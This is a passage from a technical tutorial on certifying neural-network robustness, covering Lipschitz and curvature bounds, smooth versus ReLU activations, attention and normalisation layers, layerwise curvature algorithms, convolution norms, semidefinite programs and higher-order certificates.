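The sigmoid's smaller derivatives don't make it a better choice than tanh. Since tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, a sigmoid network can reproduce any tanh network by doubling the weights into and out of each unit. The larger weights exactly cancel the smaller derivatives. For example, the sigmoid's maximum second derivative is 0.096, and 0.096 × 2² × 2 = 0.77, which is the maximum for tanh.

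The sign of the second derivative also matters, because only a downward bend of the margin shortens the certified radius. A GELU unit that contributes to the margin with weight 1 bends it downward by at most 0.108 per unit of squared input slope, and one with weight −1 by at most 0.798. Softplus never bends downward, so a softplus unit with a positive weight doesn't shorten the radius. For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi use separate upper and lower limits on the second derivative and choose between them by the sign of each weight.

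### Two repairs for ReLU

ReLU has no finite K because its slope jumps at zero, but software can hide this failure. The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, so a program that evaluates the Hessian of a ReLU network at sample points finds zeros. Take the one-input margin

g(x) = 2 − x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0 the margin is 2 and the slope is −1. With K = 0, the second-order formula would give a radius of 2. But the slope steepens to −5 after x = 0.5, and the margin reaches zero at x = 0.8.

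One repair is to replace ReLU with a softplus of adjustable sharpness β:

σ_β(x) = ln(1 + e^(βx)) / β

Its slope is the sigmoid of βx, and its second derivative peaks at β/4. It lies above ReLU by at most ln 2/β, a gap that occurs at zero. A larger β narrows the gap and raises the curvature in the same proportion. In the example, K = 4 × β/4 = β:

| β | Largest gap from ReLU | K | Second-order radius | Lipschitz radius | True distance |
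|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.173 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.017 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The margin hardly changes beyond β = 10, but the second-order radius keeps shrinking, roughly as 1/√β. It falls below the Lipschitz radius near β = 20, where K reaches the break-even value 2L(L − b)/g from the previous section. If we want a curvature certificate, we should therefore train with a soft activation instead of closely approximating an already trained ReLU network.

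These radii were derived for the softplus network. In general, to apply one to the ReLU network, we must first subtract the largest possible difference between the two margins from the softplus margin. We don't need to do so here because softplus lies above ReLU and has a negative weight, so the softplus margin never exceeds the ReLU margin. The radius of 0.67 is therefore also sound for the ReLU network.

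The other repair keeps the ReLU. In an appendix, Singla and Feizi treat ReLU networks with one hidden layer and trap each ReLU between two parabolas inside a ball of radius ρ around the input. If z₀ is a unit's input at x and w is its weight vector, then inside the ball the unit's input stays between d = z₀ − ρ‖w‖ and u = z₀ + ρ‖w‖. For d = −1 and u = 1, the parabolas are

z(z + 1)/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)²/4

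Units that raise the margin get the lower parabola, and units that reduce it get the upper one. The parabolas add up to one quadratic function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. This function may not be convex, but because it is a single quadratic, the nearest point where it equals zero can still be found exactly and efficiently.

A ball of small radius ρ gives tight parabolas, but the method can certify nothing outside the ball. Singla and Feizi search for the best ρ by bisection, starting from the range 0 to 5. The update rule printed in the appendix is reversed, since it shrinks the ball when a zero lies outside it and should enlarge it instead. In the example above, the search ends at ρ = 0.8, which is the exact distance. The method does not extend easily to deeper networks, because a parabola applied to a parabola is a polynomial of degree four.

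### Smooth activations in 1-Lipschitz networks

Many Lipschitz certificates use networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network has L ≤ 1. Smooth activations make these certificates weaker. Dividing the margin by L gives the true distance to the boundary only if the margin falls at the full rate L all the way there. During backpropagation, a 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or shorten the gradient but never lengthen it, and a tanh unit preserves it only at z = 0. If each of ten layers multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, the final slope is about 0.35, and the certificate covers about a third of the distance it could.

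Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that no choice of weights lets a nonlinear network avoid this loss. Their theorem applies to networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, never decrease and act on each number separately, as ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh do. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. ReLU preserves the gradient only while it is active, and Anil and colleagues observed that training under the norm constraint pushed ReLU units to be active, and therefore linear, most of the time.

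Their alternative is GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort can compute |x| exactly using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. The ReLU version from the first section, scaled to meet the same constraint, produces only |x|/2.

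GroupSort has kinks wherever two values in a group tie, so it has no curvature constant. Designers would therefore choose different activations for the tightest Lipschitz certificate and for a curvature certificate. Residual layers, which add their input to their output, reduce this conflict. The layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its slope is 1 or −1 except at x = 0. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. Replacing ReLU in this layer with a softplus of sharpness β changes the slope to −tanh(βx/2). The layer is still 1-Lipschitz, its slope is close to 1 or −1 except near x = 0, and its curvature constant is β/2.

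*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) shows a drawback of the sharp activations. ReLU and GroupSort networks are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at corners. The points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc. A Lipschitz certificate of size ε accepts the points where the margin exceeds εL, but the edge of that region is also made of flat pieces, so it can't follow the arc.

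The loss grows with the number of pieces that meet. Suppose the rival class occupies the corner where all of d coordinates are positive, and the margin is the largest of −x₁, …, −x_d, which is 1-Lipschitz. At the point (−a, …, −a), the certificate gives a, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, which is a√d away. With ten coordinates, the certificate covers less than a third of the distance. Leino also compares volumes in the cube of width ε on the near side of such a corner. The certificate rejects every point in the cube, although only those within ε of the corner are at risk. These points fill 79% of the cube for d = 2 and 0.25% for d = 10.

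Leino also proved that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and a margin that certifies every robust point, so the Lipschitz method itself does not cause the problem. A piecewise linear network can approximate that function, but this takes extra capacity, and Leino suggests smooth activations instead. When the paper appeared, the best deterministic certificates on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% certified accuracy, compared with over 95% accuracy for ordinary networks. Corners may explain part of that gap, but Leino acknowledges that loose bounds and excessive regularisation may also contribute.

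Leino and Anil and colleagues both compare networks to an ideal one whose margin equals the distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of this margin has length 1 almost everywhere, and its level curves are round near the boundary's corners. Stacked tanh layers don't keep the gradient at length 1, and piecewise linear layers don't produce round level curves, so the better choice depends on which problem is worse in a given network.

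### Where the bound has to hold

To derive each radius, we added up the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ, so the derivative bound has to hold at every point on that line. If the bound holds on a set of inputs that contains both ends of the line, it is enough for the set to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. The usual choices are the whole input space, a ball around x, and the box of valid images, with every pixel between 0 and 1. All three are convex, and so is the overlap of the ball and the box.

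The argument fails if the set of inputs is not convex. Suppose a margin equals 1 throughout one region and −1 throughout another, with a narrow gap between them. The slope is zero everywhere in both regions, yet a short step across the gap changes the class. So a bound that holds only on realistic images certifies nothing by itself, because the line between two photographs passes through blends of the two, which are generally not realistic images.

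A ball allows tighter bounds than all of space, as the slope of tanh near x = 2 showed earlier. But a bound that holds only within distance R of the input can certify at most R. Weng and colleagues include this cap in both of their formulas. For the Lipschitz radius it is

r = min(g/L, R)

where L is now the largest slope within the ball. For the margin tanh(x) at x = 2, with R = 0.5, the ratio g/L is 0.964/0.181 ≈ 5.3. The true distance to the boundary is 2, so the uncapped radius would be badly wrong, whereas the cap reduces it to 0.5.

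A larger ball raises the cap and also raises L. The best R is the one at which the two terms are equal:

| R | Largest slope within R | g/L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.181 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 1.38 | 0.696 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

At its best, the local bound certifies 1.38, compared with 0.96 for the global constant. The anchored constant certifies more, 1.66, because it uses the average slope over the path instead of the maximum.

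The pixel box excludes values that no image file could contain. The boundary of the linear margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 is 0.04 away from the input (0.4, 0), but the nearest boundary point, (0.376, −0.032), is invalid because a pixel can't be negative. The nearest valid boundary point is (1/3, 0), at a distance of 0.067, so the certified radius for the box could be two thirds larger if the system rejects or clips pixels outside the range. Dick and colleagues' result for random networks also assumes inputs in such a box.

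The units of the input need the same care, because many image classifiers first normalize each pixel by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, every slope is 4 times larger with respect to the original pixels than with respect to the normalized ones, and every second derivative is 16 times larger. A radius computed on normalized pixels is therefore four times too large if we read it in the original units.

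### Attention and normalisation

Some layers have bounded derivatives only on a bounded set of inputs. The simplest example is a product of two inputs, xy, whose gradient (y, x) grows with the inputs and so has no global bound. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply inputs in their self-attention layers. Apart from some linear maps, such a layer replaces each vector in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The layer computes the weights by taking dot products between pairs of tokens and applying the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and add up to 1.

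Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. In their argument, each token is a single number. A token at zero has a dot product of zero with every token, so it gives all of them equal weight. If the other tokens are far apart, a small change in this token shifts most of the weight to one side. When the dot products have coefficient 1, the derivative of this token's output with respect to its own value is 1/N plus the variance of the N tokens. For the tokens 0, s and −s, this equals (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

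Attention is Lipschitz on a closed and bounded set because its derivatives are continuous. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) gives a bound that depends on the diameter of the input set and recommends using that diameter to control how sharply the layer reacts. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the length of the sequence, and the explicit bounds that Luo and colleagues list for attention inside a ball grow with both the range of the inputs and the sequence length. For n tokens, one of these bounds is tighter than another by a factor of about √n.

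Kim and colleagues also proposed L2 attention, which bases the weights on the squared distance between two tokens instead of their dot product, so that distant tokens receive little weight. It is Lipschitz over the whole input space if both tokens pass through the same weight matrix before the comparison, but not for arbitrary matrices. For N tokens, their bound on its Euclidean Lipschitz constant grows as √N·log N. With 196 tokens, one attention head of width 64 and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 24 for a single layer. Multiplying it over 12 layers gives more than 10¹⁶, so a finite global bound can still be too large to certify anything useful.

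Transformers usually keep tokens at a moderate size with layer normalisation, which subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This bounds the inputs of the next attention layer for every possible input to the network. But the division makes the output very sensitive to small changes when a token's entries are almost equal. The token (s, −s) becomes (1, −1) for every positive s and (−1, 1) for every negative s, so the output jumps at zero. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, the first entry becomes s/√(s² + 10⁻⁵). This function has no jump, but its slope at zero is 316 and its second derivative reaches about 86,000.

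To get a useful bound, we have to show that the variance stays above some value v throughout the input set. Dividing by the standard deviation then stretches distances by at most 1/√v, or a factor of 2 for v = 0.25. Batch normalisation is easier because a trained network uses a stored mean and variance, which makes it a fixed linear map at test time. We can merge this map into the neighbouring weight matrix before computing any norms.

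Brau and colleagues describe LipsFormer, a transformer that replaces every component lacking a global bound. It compares tokens by the angle between them, with a scaling factor, and normalises by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They consider such designs more useful for stable training than for certification. As of 2026, they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

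## Computing a curvature bound layer by layer

When every layer of a network has bounded derivatives, we need to find a single curvature bound K for the whole network. Sampling the Hessian would only give an estimate, so the usual method is to bound each layer separately and combine these bounds with the chain rule.

### Combining two functions

Suppose h(x) = f(g(x)), where g stands for any inner function, not the margin. The Jacobian J of a function with several outputs is the table of all its slopes, and its spectral norm never exceeds the Lipschitz constant. By the chain rule, J_h(x) = J_f(g(x))·J_g(x). To compare this product at two inputs x and y, we change one factor at a time:

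J_h(x) − J_h(y) = J_f(g(x))·[J_g(x) − J_g(y)] + [J_f(g(x)) − J_f(g(y))]·J_g(y)

In the first term, the Jacobian of f has norm at most L_f and the bracket has norm at most K_g‖x − y‖. In the second, the bracket is at most K_f times the distance between g(x) and g(y), which is at most L_g‖x − y‖. The remaining Jacobian contributes another L_g. Adding the two terms gives the composition rule that Entesari and colleagues use:

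K_h ≤ L_f·K_g + K_f·L_g²

The first term is the curvature of the inner function multiplied by the slope of the outer one. The second is the curvature that the outer function adds. It contains L_g twice because when the inner function stretches its input, the slope of the composition becomes steeper and also changes over a shorter distance. For example, the maximum second derivative of tanh(3x) is nine times that of tanh(x).

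The rule combines the worst cases as if they all happened at the same input. For tanh(tanh(x)) it gives a bound of 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.54, but the true curvature constant is about 1.04. The outer tanh bends most sharply when its input is 0.66, and at that point the slope of the inner tanh has fallen from its maximum of 1 to 0.57.

### The Hessian as a sum over hidden units

Singla and Feizi started from an exact formula for the Hessian. For hidden layer k, let z_k be the inputs to the activations, J_k the Jacobian of z_k with respect to the image, and q_k the slopes of the margin with respect to the layer's outputs. Then

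H = Σ J_kᵀ · diag(q_k ⊙ σ″(z_k)) · J_k, summed over k = 1, …, D

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag places the result on the diagonal of a matrix. The formula is easier to read along a single direction u, where it has one term for each hidden unit:

uᵀHu = Σ q · σ″(z) · (z′)²

z′ is the rate at which the unit's input changes along u, σ″(z) is the activation's second derivative at z, and q is the derivative of the margin with respect to the unit's output. Linear maps have zero second derivative, so all the curvature comes from the activations.

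This formula holds at one input, and a global bound has to replace each factor with its worst case. With one hidden layer, only σ″ depends on the input. Setting it to its upper or lower limit in each unit gives two fixed matrices, whose extreme eigenvalues are the limits M and m used in the search for the nearest boundary point. With more layers, the slopes also vary. If s₁ and s₂ are the largest first and second derivatives of the activation, Singla and Feizi's bound is

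K = s₂ · Σ r_k² · max_j S_kj

The norm of J_k is at most r_k, where r₁ = ‖W₁‖ and r_k = s₁‖W_k‖r_{k−1}. S_kj bounds the effect of unit j on the margin. To compute it, we multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the margin, include a factor of s₁ for each activation on the path, and add up the products.

The path totals ignore cancellation between positive and negative weights. For example, a layer of 1,024 units with 1,024 inputs and random weights of ±1/32 stretches lengths by a factor of at most about 2, but each such layer can multiply the path totals by 32. A path total is therefore a loose bound on the effect of a unit several layers below the output.

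Overestimating s₁ also loosens the bound. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid as 1, although it is 1/4. The larger value is still sound, but it inflates r_k by a factor of four at each activation layer, and the bound uses the square of r_k.

### The layerwise algorithm

The algorithm of Entesari and colleagues applies the composition rule once per layer. Each layer has the form

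x ↦ Ax + Bσ(Wx)

We leave out offsets because they don't affect the bounds. An ordinary layer has A = 0 and B = I, and a residual layer has A = I. We assume the activation's slope stays between 0 and 1, as it does for tanh, the sigmoid and softplus.

The first step is to bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer. The obvious bound, ‖A‖ + ‖B‖‖W‖, ignores the fact that the activation never decreases. Entesari and colleagues use this fact through a loop transformation, a technique from control theory that writes σ(z) as z/2 plus a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. The linear half joins the rest of the layer's linear part, and the bound becomes

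L_layer = ‖A + ½BW‖ + ½‖B‖‖W‖

This bound is never larger than the obvious one. It is exact for the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, where multiplying norms gave 2 instead of 1. For this network, BW = 1 − 1 = 0, so only the second term remains, and it equals ½ × √2 × √2 = 1.

The second step is to find a Lipschitz constant L_k for the first k layers together. Multiplying the layer constants would be sound, but we get a smaller number by splitting every activation and expanding the whole network. For two ordinary layers, this gives

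L₂ = ¼‖W₂W₁‖ + ¾‖W₂‖‖W₁‖

If W₂ cancels the directions that W₁ stretches, L₂ is up to a quarter smaller than the product.

The third step bounds how fast each layer's own Jacobian can change. The Jacobian is A + B·diag(σ′(Wx))·W, and only the diagonal depends on x. If x moves by δ, the i-th diagonal entry changes by at most s₂ times |w_i·δ|, where w_i is the i-th row of W. Therefore

K_layer = s₂ · ‖B‖ · ‖W‖ · (length of the longest row of W)

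An ordinary layer has a sharper constant, s₂‖TW‖, where T is the diagonal matrix of the lengths of W's rows. Suppose W has 100 identical rows of length 0.3 and one row of length 2 at right angles to them. Its spectral norm is 3, so the first formula gives 3 × 2 × s₂ = 6s₂. The second gives 4s₂, because the long row does not point in the direction that W stretches most.

Finally, the update combines these constants:

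K_{k+1} = K_layer · L_k² + L_layer · K_k

It starts from L₀ = 1 and K₀ = 0 and moves through the network one layer at a time.

The algorithm covers more networks than Singla and Feizi's bound. It accepts residual connections, convolutions and layers with several outputs, and it needs only a Lipschitz slope, not a second derivative. It also works in other norms. For ℓ∞ changes, we measure the gradient in the dual norm ℓ1, and the factor L_g² becomes the product of the inner function's Lipschitz constants in the two norms. Entesari and colleagues compared the two curvature bounds on a six-layer MNIST network trained with a curvature penalty. They used Singla and Feizi's search in both cases, so only the value of K differed. The layerwise bound gave larger radii.

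The second step takes the most computation, because the number of multiplications needed for L_k grows with the square of k. The other constants take only about as much computation as running the layer. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the second step is unnecessary and K is the sum of the layer constants. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar closed-form sum for networks that certify the stability of control systems.

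### A network with three matrices

Our example is a tanh network with two hidden layers and three weight matrices, each of spectral norm 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, we multiply the norms to get L. A row can't be longer than its matrix's spectral norm, so we use 2 as the worst-case row length, which gives each tanh layer K_layer = 0.77 × 2 × 2 = 3.08.

| After | L | K |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 |
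| First tanh layer | 2 | 3.08 |
| Second tanh layer | 4 | 3.08 × 2² + 2 × 3.08 = 18.5 |
| Output matrix | 8 | 2 × 18.5 = 37 |

For a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1, the second-order radius is (−1 + √149)/37 ≈ 0.30, and the Lipschitz radius is 2/8 = 0.25. The second-order radius is larger because the curvature bound of 37 is below the break-even value of 2 × 8 × 7/2 = 56. Combining the two bounds raises the radius to 0.33.

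The Hessian formula gives the same K if we bound each unit's effect by a product of norms instead of a path total. The first hidden layer then contributes 0.77 × 2² × 4 = 12.3, and the second contributes 0.77 × 4² × 2 = 24.6.

Better information about the matrices can reduce K a great deal. In a wide layer, the rows are usually much shorter than the spectral norm. If the longest row has length 1, every K_layer is halved, K falls to 18.5 and the radius rises to 0.41. Entesari and Fazlyab also recommend treating the last hidden layer and the output weights as one function. The curvature constant of that function is at most

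s₂ · ‖Wᵀdiag(w)‖ · ‖W‖

where w is the row of output weights. Suppose the last hidden layer has 1,024 units and all its output weights are the same size. Since w has length 2, each weight is only 1/16. The combined function has a curvature constant of 0.77 × (2/16) × 2 ≈ 0.19, and the whole network has K = 0.19 × 2² + 4 × 1.54 ≈ 6.9. The radius is now 0.63, about twice the original figure, for a network whose spectral norms haven't changed.

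### Spectral norms of convolutions

Each of these formulas requires spectral norms. For an ordinary weight matrix W, the standard method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose until the vector converges to the direction that W stretches most. Each round takes about as much computation as two passes through the layer.

A convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, is also a linear map, but its matrix is enormous. For 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels applied to a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns (Singla and Feizi, 2019, *Fantastic Four*). Power iteration can avoid writing out the matrix by applying the convolution and its transpose directly, but the amount of computation still grows with the size of the image.

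A method by Sedghi, Gupta and Long uses the Fourier transform to compute the norm of a convolution exactly. If the filter wraps around at the edges of an n × n image, the transform splits the convolution into n² small independent matrices, one for each spatial frequency. The norm of the convolution is the largest of their norms.

Singla and Feizi's bound doesn't depend on the size of the image. They arrange the filter's weights into a matrix in four different ways, take the smallest of the four spectral norms, and multiply it by the square root of the number of pixels the filter covers. For a 3 × 3 filter, this factor is 3. A popular shortcut uses one of the four norms without the factor, which can underestimate the layer's norm and make a certificate unsound. On the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the shortcut gives 4.1, but the exact norm is 15.9.

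On that layer, Singla and Feizi's bound is 28.9. On the other 16 convolutions they measured, the bound was between 1.02 and 1.55 times the exact norm. Computing it took at most 0.034 seconds per layer, compared with up to 15.8 seconds for the Fourier method and up to 1.04 seconds for power iteration. The ratios of bound to exact norm still compound, and their product over all 17 layers is about 60.

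The proof assumes wrap-around edges and filters that move one pixel at a time, but the bound also holds for zero padding and larger steps. Padding an image with zeros is the same as placing it on a larger wrap-around image and discarding some of the outputs. Moving the filter in larger steps discards more outputs, and discarding outputs can't increase the norm.

Singla and Feizi used this bound to apply their curvature certificate to an MNIST classifier with one convolutional layer of five filters and tanh activations. The average certified radius was 0.177, compared with 0.150 for CNN-Cert, an earlier certificate for convolutional networks. When training penalised the curvature bound, the average was 0.843 with the curvature certificate and 0.214 with CNN-Cert.

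### Anchored and local bounds

Multiplying worst cases can give a bound that is far too large, even when each norm is exact. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) computes a closed-form curvature constant for attention and the normalisation before it, using the weights of a real pretrained model. This constant is 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling, although the true overestimate may be smaller. The bound on the normalisation alone is only 13 to 16 times too large, so most of the gap comes from multiplying the norms.

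One remedy is to use information about the input being certified. Entesari and colleagues adapt the composition rule to anchored constants:

K_h(x) ≤ L_f · K_g(x) + ‖J_g(x)‖ · K_f(g(x)) · L_g(x)

One of the two factors L_g becomes the actual norm of the Jacobian at x, and the other becomes an anchored constant. L_f stays global because the proof evaluates the Jacobian of f at the changed input, which can be anywhere. For tanh(tanh(x)) at x = 2, the slope of the inner tanh is only 0.071, so the second term is close to zero. The bound is 0.50 + 0.071 × 0.77 × 0.582 ≈ 0.53, about a third of the global bound of 1.54.

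The anchored constant of tanh has no closed formula. It is the slope of the steepest line from (x, tanh x) to another point on the curve, where the line is tangent. Entesari and colleagues find this tangent by bisection for a grid of values and store the results, so each unit needs only a lookup. The matrix norms now depend on x, so the calculation must be repeated for every image, whereas one global K can be used for the whole test set. On MNIST networks of several depths, anchoring substantially reduced the average Lipschitz and curvature bounds.

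Singla and Feizi tried local bounds instead, on two-layer sigmoid networks. They computed a certificate from the global bound, used it as the radius of a ball, bounded the curvature inside that ball and computed a new certificate. If the final certified radius is larger than that of the last ball, we need to confirm it with a larger ball. After five rounds, the average radius on an ordinary MNIST network had risen from 0.50 to 0.58, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 had risen from 54.17% to 58.06%. On a network trained to have low curvature, the average radius rose only from 1.57 to 1.60. Each round repeats the search for the nearest boundary point, so five rounds take about five times as much computation as the global certificate.

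The same idea gave no significant improvement for deeper networks. Singla and Feizi tried it by finding the largest σ′ and σ″ near the input over all units in all layers and putting these two values into the global formula. With thousands of units, some are almost always near the point where their activation function is steepest or bends most sharply, so the maxima over all units are barely smaller than the global limits. A useful local bound has to keep a separate range for each unit. According to Entesari and Fazlyab, Sharifi and Fazlyab developed local versions of the Hessian bound in 2024.

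### Semidefinite programs

The loop transformation uses the limits on each activation's slope, but it still multiplies norms. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same limits without separating the layers. If a unit's input changes by Δz and its output by Δa, a slope between 0 and 1 implies

Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0

Each unit provides one such inequality. LipSDP searches for non-negative weights, one per inequality, such that the weighted sum of the inequalities proves the Lipschitz bound.

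For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), equal weights are enough. Let Δa₁ and Δa₂ be the changes in the two ReLU outputs, so that Δz₁ = Δx and Δz₂ = −Δx. Multiplying out confirms that

(Δx)² − (Δa₁ + Δa₂)² = (Δx − Δa₁ + Δa₂)² + 2Δa₁(Δz₁ − Δa₁) + 2Δa₂(Δz₂ − Δa₂)

Every term on the right is at least zero, so the output never changes by more than the input does, and L = 1. In general, a computer finds the weights by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

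Each weight has to belong to a single unit. An early version of LipSDP also allowed weights that linked different units, but counterexamples showed that this could fail. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a diagonal matrix of weights, which rules out such links.

Semidefinite programs can improve a curvature bound by supplying the Lipschitz constants L_k and by bounding the change in a layer's Jacobian. For the second use, Entesari and colleagues write the entries of the Jacobian as a vector. This vector is the output of a small network with σ′ as its activation, so LipSDP applies to it. For an ordinary layer, they solve the program by hand and get the constant s₂‖TW‖ from the layerwise algorithm. This is the best constant the program can give when the upper and lower limits of the second derivative are equal in size and opposite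 in sign, as they are for tanh. This improvement therefore takes no more computation than a matrix norm.

Applying LipSDP to a whole network takes much more computation. Its matrix has one row for each input, hidden unit and output, so an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units needs 3,866 rows. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but finds that it scales far worse than multiplying norms. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several methods that calculate the Lipschitz constant exactly, all of which take exponential time.

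### Bounding the derivatives automatically

The methods so far rely on formulas for particular kinds of layers. A more general approach takes the program that computes a derivative and runs it on sets of numbers instead of single numbers. The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with a range that contains all its possible values. It works for any function that a program can differentiate, but it doesn't track how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, even though x − x is always 0.

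Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, turn the calculation of derivatives up to any chosen order into a simple program without loops or branches. They prove that the resulting bounds are sound for almost any way of representing sets of numbers. They compared intervals with zonotopes, which write each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns. Both copies of x contain the same unknowns, so x − x is exactly zero. In their tests, zonotopes made bounds up to 4.76 times more precise for first derivatives and up to 6.98 times more precise for second derivatives. For Lipschitz certification, the improvement over a leading interval tool was up to 11,850 times. However, a zonotope must store a coefficient for every unknown.

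AutoBound, the algorithm in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022), reduces a different source of looseness. A second-order certificate needs to bound the remainder of the Taylor expansion, which depends on an average of the second derivative between x and the changed input rather than on its largest value in the region. For example, when x³ is expanded around zero and x lies between −ε and ε, half the second derivative is 3x, which ranges from −3ε to 3ε. The remainder is x³, or x times x², so its coefficient ranges only from −ε to ε. AutoBound computes a range for this coefficient directly. For polynomials with terms beyond the order of the expansion, the paper proves that interval arithmetic on the k-th derivative gives a range at least k + 1 times as wide when the region is small.

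*Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) illustrates AutoBound on the function 1.5e^(3x) − 25x², expanded around x = 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 1. Over that interval, half the second derivative ranges from −18 to 111, but the coefficient of the quadratic remainder stays between −5.6 and 28.3. If this function were a margin, the certificate would depend only on the lower limits, and a bound based on the remainder would include less than a third as much downward bend.

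Linear relaxation, the method behind CROWN, bounds each activation above and below with straight lines over the range of inputs the unit can receive. Substituting these lines back through the network gives linear bounds on the output in terms of the input. Choosing the lines requires the input range of every unit, and computing the ranges for each layer takes a pass back through all the earlier layers. The run time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes.

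*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) extends linear relaxation to derivatives. Physics-informed networks approximate the solutions of differential equations, so checking their error over a region requires bounding their derivatives there. The method, ∂-CROWN, gives closed-form bounds on the first and second partial derivatives of a fully connected network. Unlike a single K, these bounds give a separate range for each derivative and tighten as the region shrinks.

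Differential equations usually have only a few input variables, but an MNIST image has 784, so the Hessian of a classifier output with respect to the image has 307,720 distinct entries. After bounding every entry, we would still have to combine the results into a bound on the spectral norm, for example by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which loses some of the precision gained. The layerwise algorithm avoids this problem because it never computes individual entries.

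## Using third and higher derivatives

The curvature certificate uses the margin's gradient at the input and allows for the largest second derivative anywhere. If we also compute the second derivative at the input, we only have to allow for how much it can change, which a bound on the third derivative limits. We can repeat this step with higher derivatives, to any order.

### The order-k certificate

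Let h(t) again be the margin at distance t from x along a unit vector u. Suppose we know h and its first k − 1 derivatives at t = 0, and the k-th derivative never exceeds M_k in size. After a distance t, the derivative of order k − 1 can have fallen by at most M_k·t. Integrating k − 1 times gives

h(r) ≥ g + h′(0)r + h″(0)r²/2 + … + h^(k−1)(0)r^(k−1)/(k−1)! − M_k·r^k/k!

The order-k certified radius is the distance up to which the right-hand side stays positive in every direction u. Order 1 is the Lipschitz certificate, with M₁ = L, and order 2 is the curvature certificate, with M₂ = K.

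At order 3, h″(0) is uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian at x. The simplest way to cover every direction is to combine the steepest slope with the sharpest downward bend, even if they point in different directions. Entesari and Fazlyab call this split-and-bound. If m is the size of the sharpest downward bend at x, or zero if there is none, the margin at distance r is at least

g − br − ½mr² − M₃r³/6

Subtracting the order-2 bound shows that this one is at least as high whenever

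r ≤ 3(K − m)/M₃

With g = 2, b = 1 and K = 4, the order-2 radius was 0.78. If m = 1 and M₃ = 6, the order-3 radius is 0.89. The two radii are equal at M₃ ≈ 11.5, and at M₃ = 50 the order-3 radius is 0.54.

### The chain rule for higher derivatives

To bound M₃, we differentiate a unit's output a = σ(z) three times. The Faà di Bruno formula, which extends the chain rule to higher derivatives, gives the result as a sum over set partitions, the ways of dividing a set into groups.

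Label the three differentiations 1, 2 and 3. Each one either acts on the activation, which adds a new factor z′, or acts on a factor that is already there and raises its order by one. Grouping the labels that acted on the same factor gives a partition of {1, 2, 3}, and each of the five partitions gives one term:

| Partition | Term |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | σ′(z)·z‴ |
| {1, 2}, {3} | σ″(z)·z″·z′ |
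| {1, 3}, {2} | σ″(z)·z″·z′ |
| {2, 3}, {1} | σ″(z)·z″·z′ |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | σ‴(z)·(z′)³ |

Adding them up gives

a‴ = σ‴(z)(z′)³ + 3σ″(z)z′z″ + σ′(z)z‴

We can check this on x⁶, written as z³ with z = x². The three terms are 48x³, 72x³ and 0, which sum to 120x³, the third derivative of x⁶.

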